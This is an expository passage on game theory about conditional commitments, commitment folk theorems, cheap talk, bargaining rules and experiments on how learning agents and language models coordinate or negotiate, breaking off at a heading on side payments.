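# Which efficient outcome conditional commitments select, and how the same commitments serve threats

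## Why conditional commitments leave so many outcomes possible

In game theory, a commitment is a binding decision about how to act, made before the other players act. For example, a seller can commit by sending an agent to market with irrevocable orders not to sell below a certain price. A conditional commitment is binding and publicly visible, and its content depends on what the other players have committed to. An everyday example is a contract that binds me only if you sign it too. Thomas Schelling wrote about the strategic value of commitment in the 1950s, and Nigel Howard tried to build a theory of conditional commitments in 1971. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modelled them as computer programs that read each other before they act.

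People who each act sensibly on their own can all end up worse off than they needed to be. Conditional commitments can help them avoid this, but can also sustain many other outcomes, some much better for one player than for the other.

### The Work–Rest game

Two players share a project. Each chooses to Work or Rest without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

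| | Player 2 Works | Player 2 Rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Works** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 Rests** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player Works, a player gets 6 by resting and 5 by working. If the other Rests, a player gets 2 by resting and 0 by working. Rest is better either way, so both players Rest. That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma.

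Both players would prefer (5, 5) to (2, 2). An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Both Rest, which gives (2, 2), is therefore inefficient. The other three cells are efficient, even the two where one player works and gets 0 while the other rests and gets 6, because any change that helped the worker would hurt the rester. Players can also use lotteries over the cells. The payoff pairs of all efficient outcomes then form the efficient frontier, which here consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 6) to (5, 5) and the other from (5, 5) to (6, 0).

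A player's security level is the payoff it can get even when the others do their worst to it. In this game, the worst a partner can do is Rest, and the best reply is to Rest too, which gives a payoff of 2. Both players therefore have a security level of 2, and neither has any reason to agree to less.

An unconditional promise does not help in this game, because a player who binds itself to Work gives the other a reason to Rest and ends up with 0. Unconditional commitments do help in some games, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes in its review of the field, typically when a player improves the outcome by ruling out one of its own threatening moves. Neither player has such a move to give up here. Each wants to promise "I will Work if you will", but that promise is hard to make precise.

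### Two lawyers

Two conditional promises can contradict each other. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. One will go if and only if the other goes, while the other will go if and only if the first stays at home. No pair of actions fits both promises. Two competing shops have the same problem if each advertises that it will undercut the other by $50. If each person planning the holiday instead promises to go if and only if the other goes, they can keep their promises by both going or both staying at home, and the promises do not determine which they will do.

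*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the circle by changing what a promise depends on. Each player picks a commitment device, such as a contract, an instructed delegate or a program, to carry out a commitment on the player's behalf. The action a device produces depends on which device the other player has picked, not on the action that other device produces, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions.

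Their illustration is a divorce. He and she can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive against everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate when they face another flexible lawyer and are aggressive in every other case. Lawyers know each other's type. Each spouse can also decline to hire anyone and simply act. With Work for "cooperative", Rest for "aggressive" and the payoffs above, the full game looks like this:

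| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, Works | No lawyer, Rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **No lawyer, Works** | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **No lawyer, Rests** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Comparing the top row with the others shows that the flexible lawyer is never worse for player 1 than any alternative, and is strictly better against another flexible lawyer. Hiring two flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, and the couple cooperates in a game played once. If either player fires the flexible lawyer to take advantage, the other side's lawyer turns aggressive, and the player who deviated gets at most 2.

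The two bottom rows keep the arrangement voluntary in the sense Kalai and colleagues define. A player who stays out can choose any action of the original game, and the other side's device cannot detect which one. The flexible lawyer therefore rests even against an unrepresented spouse who plans to Work.

Hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, with payoffs (2, 2). But choosing between the two equilibria is easy, because a client never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer. With so few kinds of lawyer available, there is only one good outcome to agree on. There is more than one when the players can choose from a full range of commitment devices.

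### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary collection of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its security level. Feasible payoffs include those from lotteries over outcomes, even lotteries in which the two players' actions depend on the same draw. The result is called a folk theorem, a name taken from the theory of repeated games, where players can support exactly this set of payoffs by punishing one another later. Here the game is played once, and the players rely on the devices instead of later punishment. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters describe the equilibrium set the same way and point to later extensions to players with private information.

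The proof builds the collection explicitly. Each player hands in three things:

1. a name for an outcome, where "outcome" may mean a lottery over the cells of the game;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action, which is what the device does when the other player has not made the matching commitment.

If both players name the same outcome, their devices carry it out. If they name different outcomes, or if either player leaves the name blank, each device plays its owner's fallback action.

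The numbers let the players run the lottery without a trusted coin. Suppose both players name the outcome "both Work with probability 0.8, player 1 Works alone with probability 0.2", which is worth 4 to player 1 and 5.2 to player 2. Player 2 prefers the second case, so it has a reason to bias the draw. To prevent this, the devices add the two players' numbers and keep only the fractional part. If player 1 submits 0.35 and player 2 submits 0.70, the sum is 1.05 and the fractional part is 0.05, which is below 0.8, so both Work. If either player picks its number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniformly random whatever the other player submits, so the other player cannot bias the draw.

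Naming this outcome is an equilibrium when both players choose Rest as the fallback. A player who names something else, or nothing, can get at most 2, because the partner then Rests. Player 1 would give up 4 for that and player 2 would give up 5.2, so neither deviates. The same argument works for any outcome that gives both players at least 2, and for no other, since a player offered less could stay out and secure 2.

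In the Work–Rest game with no money changing hands, every point of the frontier from (2, 5.6) through (5, 5) to (5.6, 2) can be an equilibrium, and so can every point underneath it, down to (2, 2). On the frontier between (0, 6) and (5, 5), player 2's payoff is 6 minus a fifth of player 1's, so it is 5.6 when player 1 gets the security level of 2. The players reach this point when both Work with probability 0.4 and player 1 Works alone with probability 0.6. The endpoint (5.6, 2) is the mirror image. Two players who both leave the name blank and Rest are also in equilibrium, because neither can create a match alone, so the availability of commitments does not by itself guarantee that anyone gains from them.

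The proof uses infinitely many devices, but this contributes little to the wide range of possible outcomes. Kalai and colleagues give a finite version in which the probabilities come in steps of 1/n. With steps of one tenth, the devices can still support thirteen efficient outcomes in the Work–Rest game.

Lotteries affect the range of possible outcomes in the Work–Rest game. Bastianello and Ismail's devices react to actions, and when two promises do not determine an outcome, both players get the worst payoff in the game. Their folk theorem covers only outcomes without lotteries. In the Work–Rest game, it leaves both Work and both Rest, and only one of these is efficient. But other games have more than one efficient outcome even without lotteries. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two parents dispute the custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the insister gets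 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. The two outcomes in which one parent insists and the other yields are both efficient, and each parent prefers a different one.

In the Work–Rest game, the fallback action is simply Rest, because that is the harshest thing one player can do to the other. In other games, the harshest punishment may be to act unpredictably. Kalai and colleagues describe a trend-setter who gains by wearing a different style from a copier, who gains by matching. If the copier always punished with style A, the trend-setter could wear style B and get 3, but a copier who tosses a coin between the styles holds the trend-setter to 2. The proof therefore lets players draw the fallback action at random when they choose a device, and it excludes devices that could react to the result. Tennenholtz's programs could also randomise, but his theorem covers only lotteries in which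 the two players draw independently, so the best equal payoff he could reach in this game was 3⅛ each, compared with 5 each from a joint lottery.

All this assumes that the devices are visible and binding. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that this may be impractical, because agents would have to reveal their commitment strategies or, if they are artificial, even their source code. Kalai and colleagues say that they aimed to map what is mathematically possible, and they leave the question of which devices are natural to later work.

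### What happens when the names differ

Suppose each player names one of three efficient outcomes, worth (4, 5.2), (5, 5) and (5.2, 4), with Rest as the fallback.

| | Player 2 names (4, 5.2) | Player 2 names (5, 5) | Player 2 names (5.2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names (4, 5.2)** | 4, 5.2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 names (5, 5)** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 names (5.2, 4)** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5.2, 4 |

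If both players name the same outcome, their choices form an equilibrium. If they name different outcomes, both get what they would have got without any commitments. No row is best whatever the other player does, so the simple argument for the flexible lawyer no longer applies. Player 1 should name (5, 5) if it expects player 2 to name (5, 5), and (4, 5.2) if it expects player 2 to name that instead. A player can't use the theorem to work out which to expect.

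There is even an equilibrium in which the players usually fail to name the same outcome. Each names its own favourite about 44 per cent of the time, (5, 5) about 29 per cent and the other's favourite about 27 per cent, and neither can do better by changing its own odds. They match a little less than a third of the time, and each gets about 2.87 on average, not much more than it would get by resting.

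The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which one the players will choose. Its counterpart for repeated games has the same gap, which *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls a weak point. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) observes that research on programs that read each other's code has also concentrated on the equilibria and not on the players' failure to coordinate on one of them. In a well-known early example, Preston McAfee's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, so two slightly different versions defect against each other even if both were written with the same good intentions.

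Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office that has a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. Either may sign any contract, but a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They write that without communication, it is hard to imagine the two picking the same contract. They think agreement is fairly likely if the two can talk beforehand, even without binding themselves, because real buyers and sellers manage it. Their theorem does not establish this. They also suggest limiting the available contracts to those with efficient or "fair" outcomes. Allowing only efficient outcomes would remove (2, 2) but leave the whole frontier. Allowing only fair ones requires a bargaining rule, a formula for picking one efficient outcome, and the players would have to agree on that rule.

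### Delegates with public contracts

An older result seems to provide what is missing. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which each player (the "principal") hires a delegate to play under a contract that everybody can read. It shows that every efficient outcome can become the *unique* subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates, meaning the only equilibrium that remains one at every later stage of play.

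Summaries of the result differ on how much it covers. Kalai and colleagues, who include one of its three authors, describe it more narrowly. In their summary, it covers lottery-free outcomes that improve on some lottery-free equilibrium of the original game, and such outcomes "can be obtained" at an equilibrium. They do not mention uniqueness. The Work–Rest game suggests that some such limit is necessary. The outcome with a lone worker, (0, 6), is efficient, but no principal would accept 0 when it could get 2 by hiring a delegate with orders to Rest. The outcome where both Work fits either summary. Under the narrower one, the theorem does not apply to the game of the trend-setter and the copier, because that game has no lottery-free equilibrium to improve on.

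In Merzoni (2008), *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, a delegate's pay depends on the principal's payoff but stops rising at the value the principal would get if the players maximised their joint payoff. In the Work–Rest game, that value is 5. Resting against a partner who Works would bring the principal 6, but the delegate gains nothing from the extra 1 and so is willing to Work. Both Work therefore becomes an equilibrium between the delegates, but Both Rest remains one as well, so flat pay alone does not ensure a unique outcome in this small game. Merzoni also notes that a delegate who earns the same for a wide range of actions has no reason to choose the laborious ones, so the result would break down if effort were costly and hidden. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, avoids this problem by letting the contracts depend on one another,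 which earlier models of delegation had generally ruled out, and proves a folk theorem that holds with hidden actions.

Even if the uniqueness claim holds in full, it does not determine which efficient outcome occurs. One game cannot have two different unique equilibria, so if *every* efficient outcome can be the unique one, the contracts must differ from case to case. One set of contracts makes (5, 5) the delegates' only equilibrium outcome, and another would do the same for some other efficient outcome. A principal who wants the second outcome will want the second set of contracts, so principals who disagreed about what to play will now disagree about which contracts to sign.

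Restricting the contracts that principals may write can also produce a unique equilibrium. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, show this with two firms that choose how much to produce. If owners may tie a manager's pay only to the firm's own revenues and costs, they can shift the manager's whole response to the rival up or down but cannot change how steeply it reacts, and there is only one equilibrium. If pay can also depend on the rival's profits, the owners control the steepness too and can support any division of the market that leaves each owner at least its security level. This is because an equilibrium restricts a contract only near the resulting outcome, and a sufficiently flexible contract can meet that restriction at almost any outcome.

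Narrow contracts leave a single equilibrium, but both owners are worse off in it than if they had never hired managers. The output that Polo and Tedeschi derive implies a profit of 0.08 for each firm, in units where ordinary competition without delegates gives 0.11 and joint profit maximisation gives 0.125.

Conditional commitments leave two questions open. The first is which point on the frontier the players will reach, and what could lead two separate players to name the same one. In the Work–Rest game, they could end up at (5, 5), at (2, 5.6) or somewhere between. The second is what the fallback action may be used for. Rest is what each player would have done anyway, but the folk theorem works equally well with a fallback that harms both players, because nobody has to carry it out in equilibrium. A player who may choose any fallback can therefore choose one to pressure the other into accepting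 a less favorable point on the frontier.

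## Agreeing on a fair point by talk or by rule

The simplest way for two players to find out which point to name is to ask each other. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) survey what talk can achieve when it neither binds the players nor directly affects their payoffs. They report that some economists assume such talk leads players to an efficient equilibrium. They reject this as a general claim, but conditional commitments provide about the best conditions for it to hold.

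### Why talk might be enough

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. If Roberto believes her, she wants to go there. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to go to Eatery 2. The statement passes both tests, and they eat together.

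Without commitment devices, "I will Work" fails both tests in the Work–Rest game. A player wants its partner to Work whatever it plans to do itself, and it still prefers to Rest after making the announcement. With commitment devices, an announcement can pass both tests. Suppose player 1 announces that it will name (5, 5), with Rest as the fallback for both players. If player 2 believes this, it names (5, 5) too, and player 1 then wants to keep its word. If player 1 secretly plans to name something else, lying gains it nothing, because it gets 2 from a mismatch whichever outcome player 2 names.

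Matching commitments with Rest as the fallback also remove the extra payoff for misleading a partner, a worry that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also catches rabbits. She would therefore urge her partner to hunt stag whatever she planned to do herself, so Aumann concludes that her partner learns nothing from what she says. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still help. Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, find that in this game talk about intentions before play selects the efficient outcome, but talk about commitments already made is useless.

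Other theoretical results favour talk. Sobel and Kim (1995) model a population of players who talk before a game and periodically switch to strategies that are doing better. If the players have no conflict of interest, only the efficient outcome is stable, but in general games the set of stable payoffs is typically large. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, let players have different, private preferences. They study equilibria that players would keep even if they could talk and renegotiate again, and show that players never miscoordinate in them. This is a strong result, but it depends largely on the definition, which excludes equilibria that further talk would upset.

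A fair deal is also possible when the item cannot be divided. The parents in the custody game could toss a coin to decide who gets 3 and who gets 2. If they have no mediator to toss it, they can sign a contract proposed by Kalai and colleagues that has the same effect. Each parent submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal odds gets 2.5 on average, no matter what the other parent writes. Instead of using envelopes, each parent can openly post a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract then compares how many prime factors the numbers have. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody else can work out how many there are until the parents reveal them.

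Players who cannot talk may still settle on the same outcome. Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a solution that stands out to everyone for reasons beyond the payoffs. He asked people where they would go if they had planned to meet someone in New York but had forgotten to agree on a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. In the Work–Rest game, (5, 5) is an obvious candidate for a focal point because it is equal, has the highest total, and is the only efficient equilibrium outcome that needs no lottery.

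Farrell and Rabin think economists make too much of focal points, since people with a coordination problem can usually talk. A focal point may also be a poor choice. If the restaurant everyone in town thinks of first is a worse one by the railway station, Susan and Roberto get 1 each by relying on it, when they could have got 3 each by talking.

### What talk guarantees when interests conflict

Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. An evening together is worth 2 to the one who gets the preferred event and 1 to the other, and an evening apart is worth 0 to both. Suppose they announce their plans simultaneously and name different events. Each statement is self-committing and self-signalling, but together the statements don't settle which event they will attend. Farrell and Rabin call this a "sidewalk shuffle", after two pedestrians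 who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other.

The game also has fair equilibria, in which Pat and Chris use their announcements as a coin toss. Farrell and Rabin doubt that ordinary talk leads to these equilibria, because each partner will argue for their own preferred event. They cite a laboratory experiment on a similar game. Two-way talk seemed much less effective there than one-way talk, although many subjects announced moves they would not have wanted to carry out. A binding contract helps Pat and Chris, since one can propose the coin toss and the other can sign. But either can just as easily propose a contract for their own preferred event and wait for the other to sign.

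The main result of Rabin (1994), *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, is that if players can talk for a long time and do reach an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in its own worst efficient equilibrium. The intuition is that a player can always stop arguing and say "You choose". Rabin rejects the stronger claims that talk always produces an equilibrium and that the equilibrium will be efficient.

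The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the custody game, it gives each parent at least 2, whereas without talk there is an equilibrium in which each parent insists 60 per cent of the time and gets only 1.2. In the Work–Rest game with a full range of commitment devices, the guarantee is worthless because a player's worst efficient equilibrium gives that player only the security level of 2. The more outcomes the devices can support, the worse the result of saying "You choose" can be.

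As a remedy, Rabin's *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* explores how negotiating over only a focal set of equilibria can make the result more efficient. If the players in the Work–Rest game took only (4, 5.2), (5, 5) and (5.2, 4) seriously, a player who said "You choose" would get at least 4. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* points out that Rabin's guarantee holds if the players know each other's strategies, but not if each may be wrong about what the other will do.

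### Four bargaining rules

Players who can't agree on a point might still agree on a bargaining rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out four common rules. Here v₁ and v₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get from any deal the other would not refuse outright.

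To see how the rules differ, suppose two players must choose a joint project. Project A gives payoffs of (4, 4), project B gives (10, 0), and failing to agree gives (0, 0). They may also agree on a lottery between the projects, so the efficient frontier is the line from (4, 4) to (10, 0), m₁ is 10 and m₂ is 4.

| Rule | What it selects | Payoffs | Chance of project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the highest product (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂) | 5, 3.33 | 1/6 |
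| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the efficient point where (v₁ − d₁)/(v₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂) | 6.25, 2.5 | 3/8 |
| Egalitarian | the efficient point where the smaller of v₁ − d₁ and v₂ − d₂ is highest | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | the highest sum v₁ + v₂ | 10, 0 | 1 |

The Nash rule gives player 1 a one-in-six chance of its favourite project, because the product of the players' gains on this line is highest at (5, 3.33). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps the gains in proportion to the most each player could gain, which is 10 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.

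All four rules select efficient outcomes and are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' labels only swaps their payoffs. Arguments for one rule over another are therefore based on other properties (axioms).

One of these axioms is that the units of each player's payoffs should not matter. If the players' payoffs have no common scale, doubling all of player 2's payoffs only changes the units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the same lottery after the doubling. The utilitarian rule switches from project B to project A, because A now has the higher total, and the egalitarian rule moves from A for certain to a 2/7 chance of B. Anyone who uses the utilitarian or egalitarian rule therefore has to believe that one player's gain is comparable with the other's.

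Another axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing an unchosen option leave the choice unchanged. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates it. Suppose project B is replaced with one that pays (8, 1.33), which lies on the same line. The old choice of (6.25, 2.5) is still available, but player 1's best possible payoff falls from 10 to 8, so the rule selects (5.71, 2.86) instead.

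Finally, resource monotonicity requires that no player lose when some outcome improves. If project B improves from (10, 0) to (20, 0), player 2 still gets 4 under the egalitarian rule, but falls from 3.33 to 2.5 under the Nash rule and from 2.5 to 2.22 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as satisfying this axiom, but the example shows that it satisfies only a narrower version, in which player 2 cannot lose from new possibilities that leave player 1's best payoff unchanged.

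Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that is efficient, impartial, independent of units and independent of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in 1975 that theirs is the only one that satisfies the first three of these conditions and the narrower form of monotonicity. Players can use these theorems to see what they commit to when they adopt a rule, but a player who dislikes the result can reject one of the conditions.

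### Splitting money moves the dispute

Much of this disagreement disappears if the players can transfer payoffs freely, as they can when they care only about money. Both players then want project B, because it produces 10 in total and A produces only 8. The frontier consists of every way to split 10. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select (5, 5). The utilitarian rule selects project B but does not determine the split.

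The same thing happens for any total M and any disagreement point. Each player gets its disagreement payoff plus half the gain from agreeing, so player 1 gets

v₁ = d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

If player 1 could get 4 without an agreement and player 2 could get nothing, the split would be (7, 3). Player 1 gains half a unit for every unit added to its own disagreement payoff or taken off player 2's. Two players who agree on the rule can therefore still dispute the disagreement point, and Nash's theory of chosen threats, discussed later, makes this dispute part of the game. Some models fix the point by assumption. In Merzoni's duopoly, for example, it is the profit that the owners would make if they could not renegotiate their managers' contracts. But real negotiators may not accept each other's choice of disagreement point.

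### Each side prefers the rule that favours it

Without transfers, player 1 in the two-project example gets 4 under the egalitarian rule, 5 under the Nash rule, 6.25 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 10 under the utilitarian rule. Player 2 gets 4, 3.33, 2.5 and 0, in the same order. The players rank the rules in opposite orders because every rule selects a point on the same frontier. The main objection to settling the matter by rule is that choosing a rule amounts to choosing a point, so the players have the same reasons to disagree. Designers also have to choose between rules. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), in which two agents share a lottery over efficient joint plans, compares these four rules and notes that the agents' strategies may depend on which one they use.

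Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement and tested how it affects learning agents. They had in mind companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy the systems without coordinating.

The simplest test by Stastny and colleagues was a repeated game with payoffs of (4, 1) if both players choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between them. A more complex test took place on a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can take a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Under a norm that also takes equality into account, the disadvantaged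 player can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation. For comparison, the researchers included a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game, each with a single cooperative outcome.

Some agents learned to cooperate according to a welfare function and to punish a partner who departed from it. The function was either utilitarian or "inequity-averse" (total reward minus a penalty for inequality). A score of 0 meant that cooperation failed, and a score of 1 meant that the result was the best possible under at least one of the two functions.

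In the games with one cooperative outcome, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated. In the new coin game, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95, but a utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one scored 0.12. An agent sometimes mistook its partner's norm for cheating and punished it.

The score depended on which player held which norm. It was 0.92 when the norms were swapped between the two roles, probably because each agent then followed the norm that favoured the other, so neither tried to take more than the other would give. The score was lower when each agent held the norm that favoured itself, which is the combination to expect when principals choose norms for themselves.

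Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents that accept both norms. A flexible agent switches at random between the norms when it sees the other agent following one of them, and punishes only behaviour that fits neither. Two flexible agents playing each other scored 0.91, and a flexible agent paired with a rigid one scored between 0.69 and 0.95. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid one's norm. A principal who expects to meet flexible agents therefore does better with a rigid one, and if both principals choose rigid agents for this reason, their agents score 0.12 again.

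However, if each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it, and each player insists on the norm it prefers, neither does better than it would have by accepting the other's norm. If a player could do better by insisting, it would have a reason to deviate from the other's norm, so that norm would not be an equilibrium.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they give little evidence of how common it is. The games were small, the agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers supplied the norms by hand.

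Later work has mostly used language models, which reach agreement more readily but do not reliably reach good agreements. In the 160 buyer–seller tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), 21.2 per cent of Claude's deals and 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's came close to the efficient frontier. Only just over 8 per cent of each model's deals were both efficient and fair, even though the fairness standard allowed splits as lopsided as about 72 to 28. The frontier in these tasks consists of every split of a fixed total, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select equal shares, so disagreement between those rules cannot explain the result.

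*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people conceded out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Accepting most offers avoids deadlock, but it lets whoever makes the offers decide the split. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a cooperative variant of the board game Diplomacy, where language models achieved high total welfare but could still be exploited.

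Negotiations can still deadlock. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles in 135 trials. Fairness goals seemed to make agreement easier, but some negotiations never converged. When only one side had a fairness goal, the effect depended on which side it was.

### Disagreeing about what would happen without a deal

Bargaining rules take the disagreement point as given. Players with different beliefs about it may find no deal that both accept, even in a symmetric game. The game of Chicken shows why, with payoffs from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

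| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

An obvious deal is to toss a coin to decide who Dares and who Swerves, which is worth 3 to each player. But suppose each player expects that without a deal, it will Dare and the other will Swerve. Each then expects 5 and will reject any deal worth less. No outcome is worth more than 6 in total, so no deal can satisfy both. Players can reject the coin toss even if they aren't certain the other will Swerve. A player who plans to Dare and thinks the other will Swerve with probability p expects 14p − 9, which is more than 3 when p is above 6/7. If both are that confident, they turn down the coin toss, both Dare, and each gets −9.

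Discussing their expectations may not help the players. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, a player can claim to expect its preferred equilibrium just to convince the other to Swerve. Because the player can have this reason to make the claim whatever it believes, the claim is not what Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling.

Conditional commitments do not remove the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives an example in which two people send AI assistants to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth (3, 1), slot 2 is worth (1, 3), slot 3 is worth (1, 1), and not meeting is worth (0, 0). Each person thinks the other's program will probably insist on its owner's favourite slot but give way to any program that never gives way. This is reasonable to expect, because such a program takes advantage of opponents that give way and avoids a clash with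 those that don't. Each person's best response is to submit a program that never gives way, so both do, and they don't meet. Safe Pareto improvements, discussed below, aim to help players in this position without requiring them to agree on a default.

### When symmetry or a shared norm narrows the choice

The objection is weaker in symmetric games. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial welfare function recommends a symmetric solution in these games if the players can use a joint lottery. In the Work–Rest game, all four rules select (5, 5), so players who share only a preference for impartiality have just their beliefs left to disagree about.

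The rules can exclude much of the frontier even in an asymmetric game. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), and observe that no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher. If lotteries are allowed and disagreement pays nothing, the four rules select points between (10.33, 10.33) and (15, 10). This rules out two-thirds of the frontier, and the remaining points differ by at most a third of a unit for player 2. In the two-project example, the rules exclude nothing, because the egalitarian and utilitarian choices are the two ends of the frontier.

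Players may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which side they will be on. Someone with an equal chance of being either player in the two-project example expects 5 under the utilitarian rule, about 4.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 4.17 under Nash and 4 under the egalitarian rule. Both players would therefore choose the utilitarian rule in advance. Once they know their roles, whoever is player 2 would want to get out of the agreement, so it has to be binding from the start.

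Players can also agree on a fair point by convention, which takes less deliberation. Farrell and Rabin concede that when nobody clearly controls the conversation, a rigid social convention may serve players better than talk. Artificial agents may share such conventions because they learned from the same material. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models coordination questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. When explicitly told to coordinate, a selection of open-weight models was competitive with the Amsterdam participants but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. In the Nottingham comparison, the models tended to choose central options and missed cultural cues. More reasoning did not help, but asking for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to human level or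 above.

They also tested a game with conflicting interests, in which two players divide disks on a board. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If not, both lose a fifth of its value. GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points when paired with recorded human choices, and the people averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its human partners averaged 18.8. Prompting the larger model to play greedily reduced its own score to 27.3.

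Such shared norms depend on how developers train the agents. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews evidence that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from the initial training on text. It also cites Lewis and colleagues, who found that further training to maximise reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides in a negotiation game, and Chawla and colleagues, who recovered nearly symmetric outcomes by redesigning the training curriculum. A principal who cares only about its own payoff has a clear motive to train for reward and no obvious reason to restore the symmetry afterwards.

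## What happens when players bargain through binding offers

Players who can't agree on a fair rule may still be able to pay each other to cooperate. They can do this with side payments, which are transfers that one player promises another in advance and makes only if the players take certain actions. Many economists expect such promises to lead to an efficient outcome if making and enforcing them costs nothing.

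This expectation goes back to Ronald Coase, who in 1960 discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose the cattle do 10 worth of damage and the extra grazing is worth 6 to the rancher. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher between 6 and 10 to keep them off, and both gain. If the law forbids it, the rancher would have to pay at least 10 for permission, which is more than the grazing is worth. The cattle stay off the crops either way, and the law affects only whether the farmer pays the rancher.

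Economists call this the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) reviewed it after sixty years and found that it is hard to state in a way everyone accepts. Its practical relevance is also contested. Some economists want it to be the default for policy on harmful side effects, while one critic would confine it to a "transactions costs-free fairyland".

Only the rancher's behaviour causes harm in Coase's example, so only the farmer needs to make an offer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's choice affects the other, and both have a reason to make offers at the same time.

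### An offer that undoes cooperation

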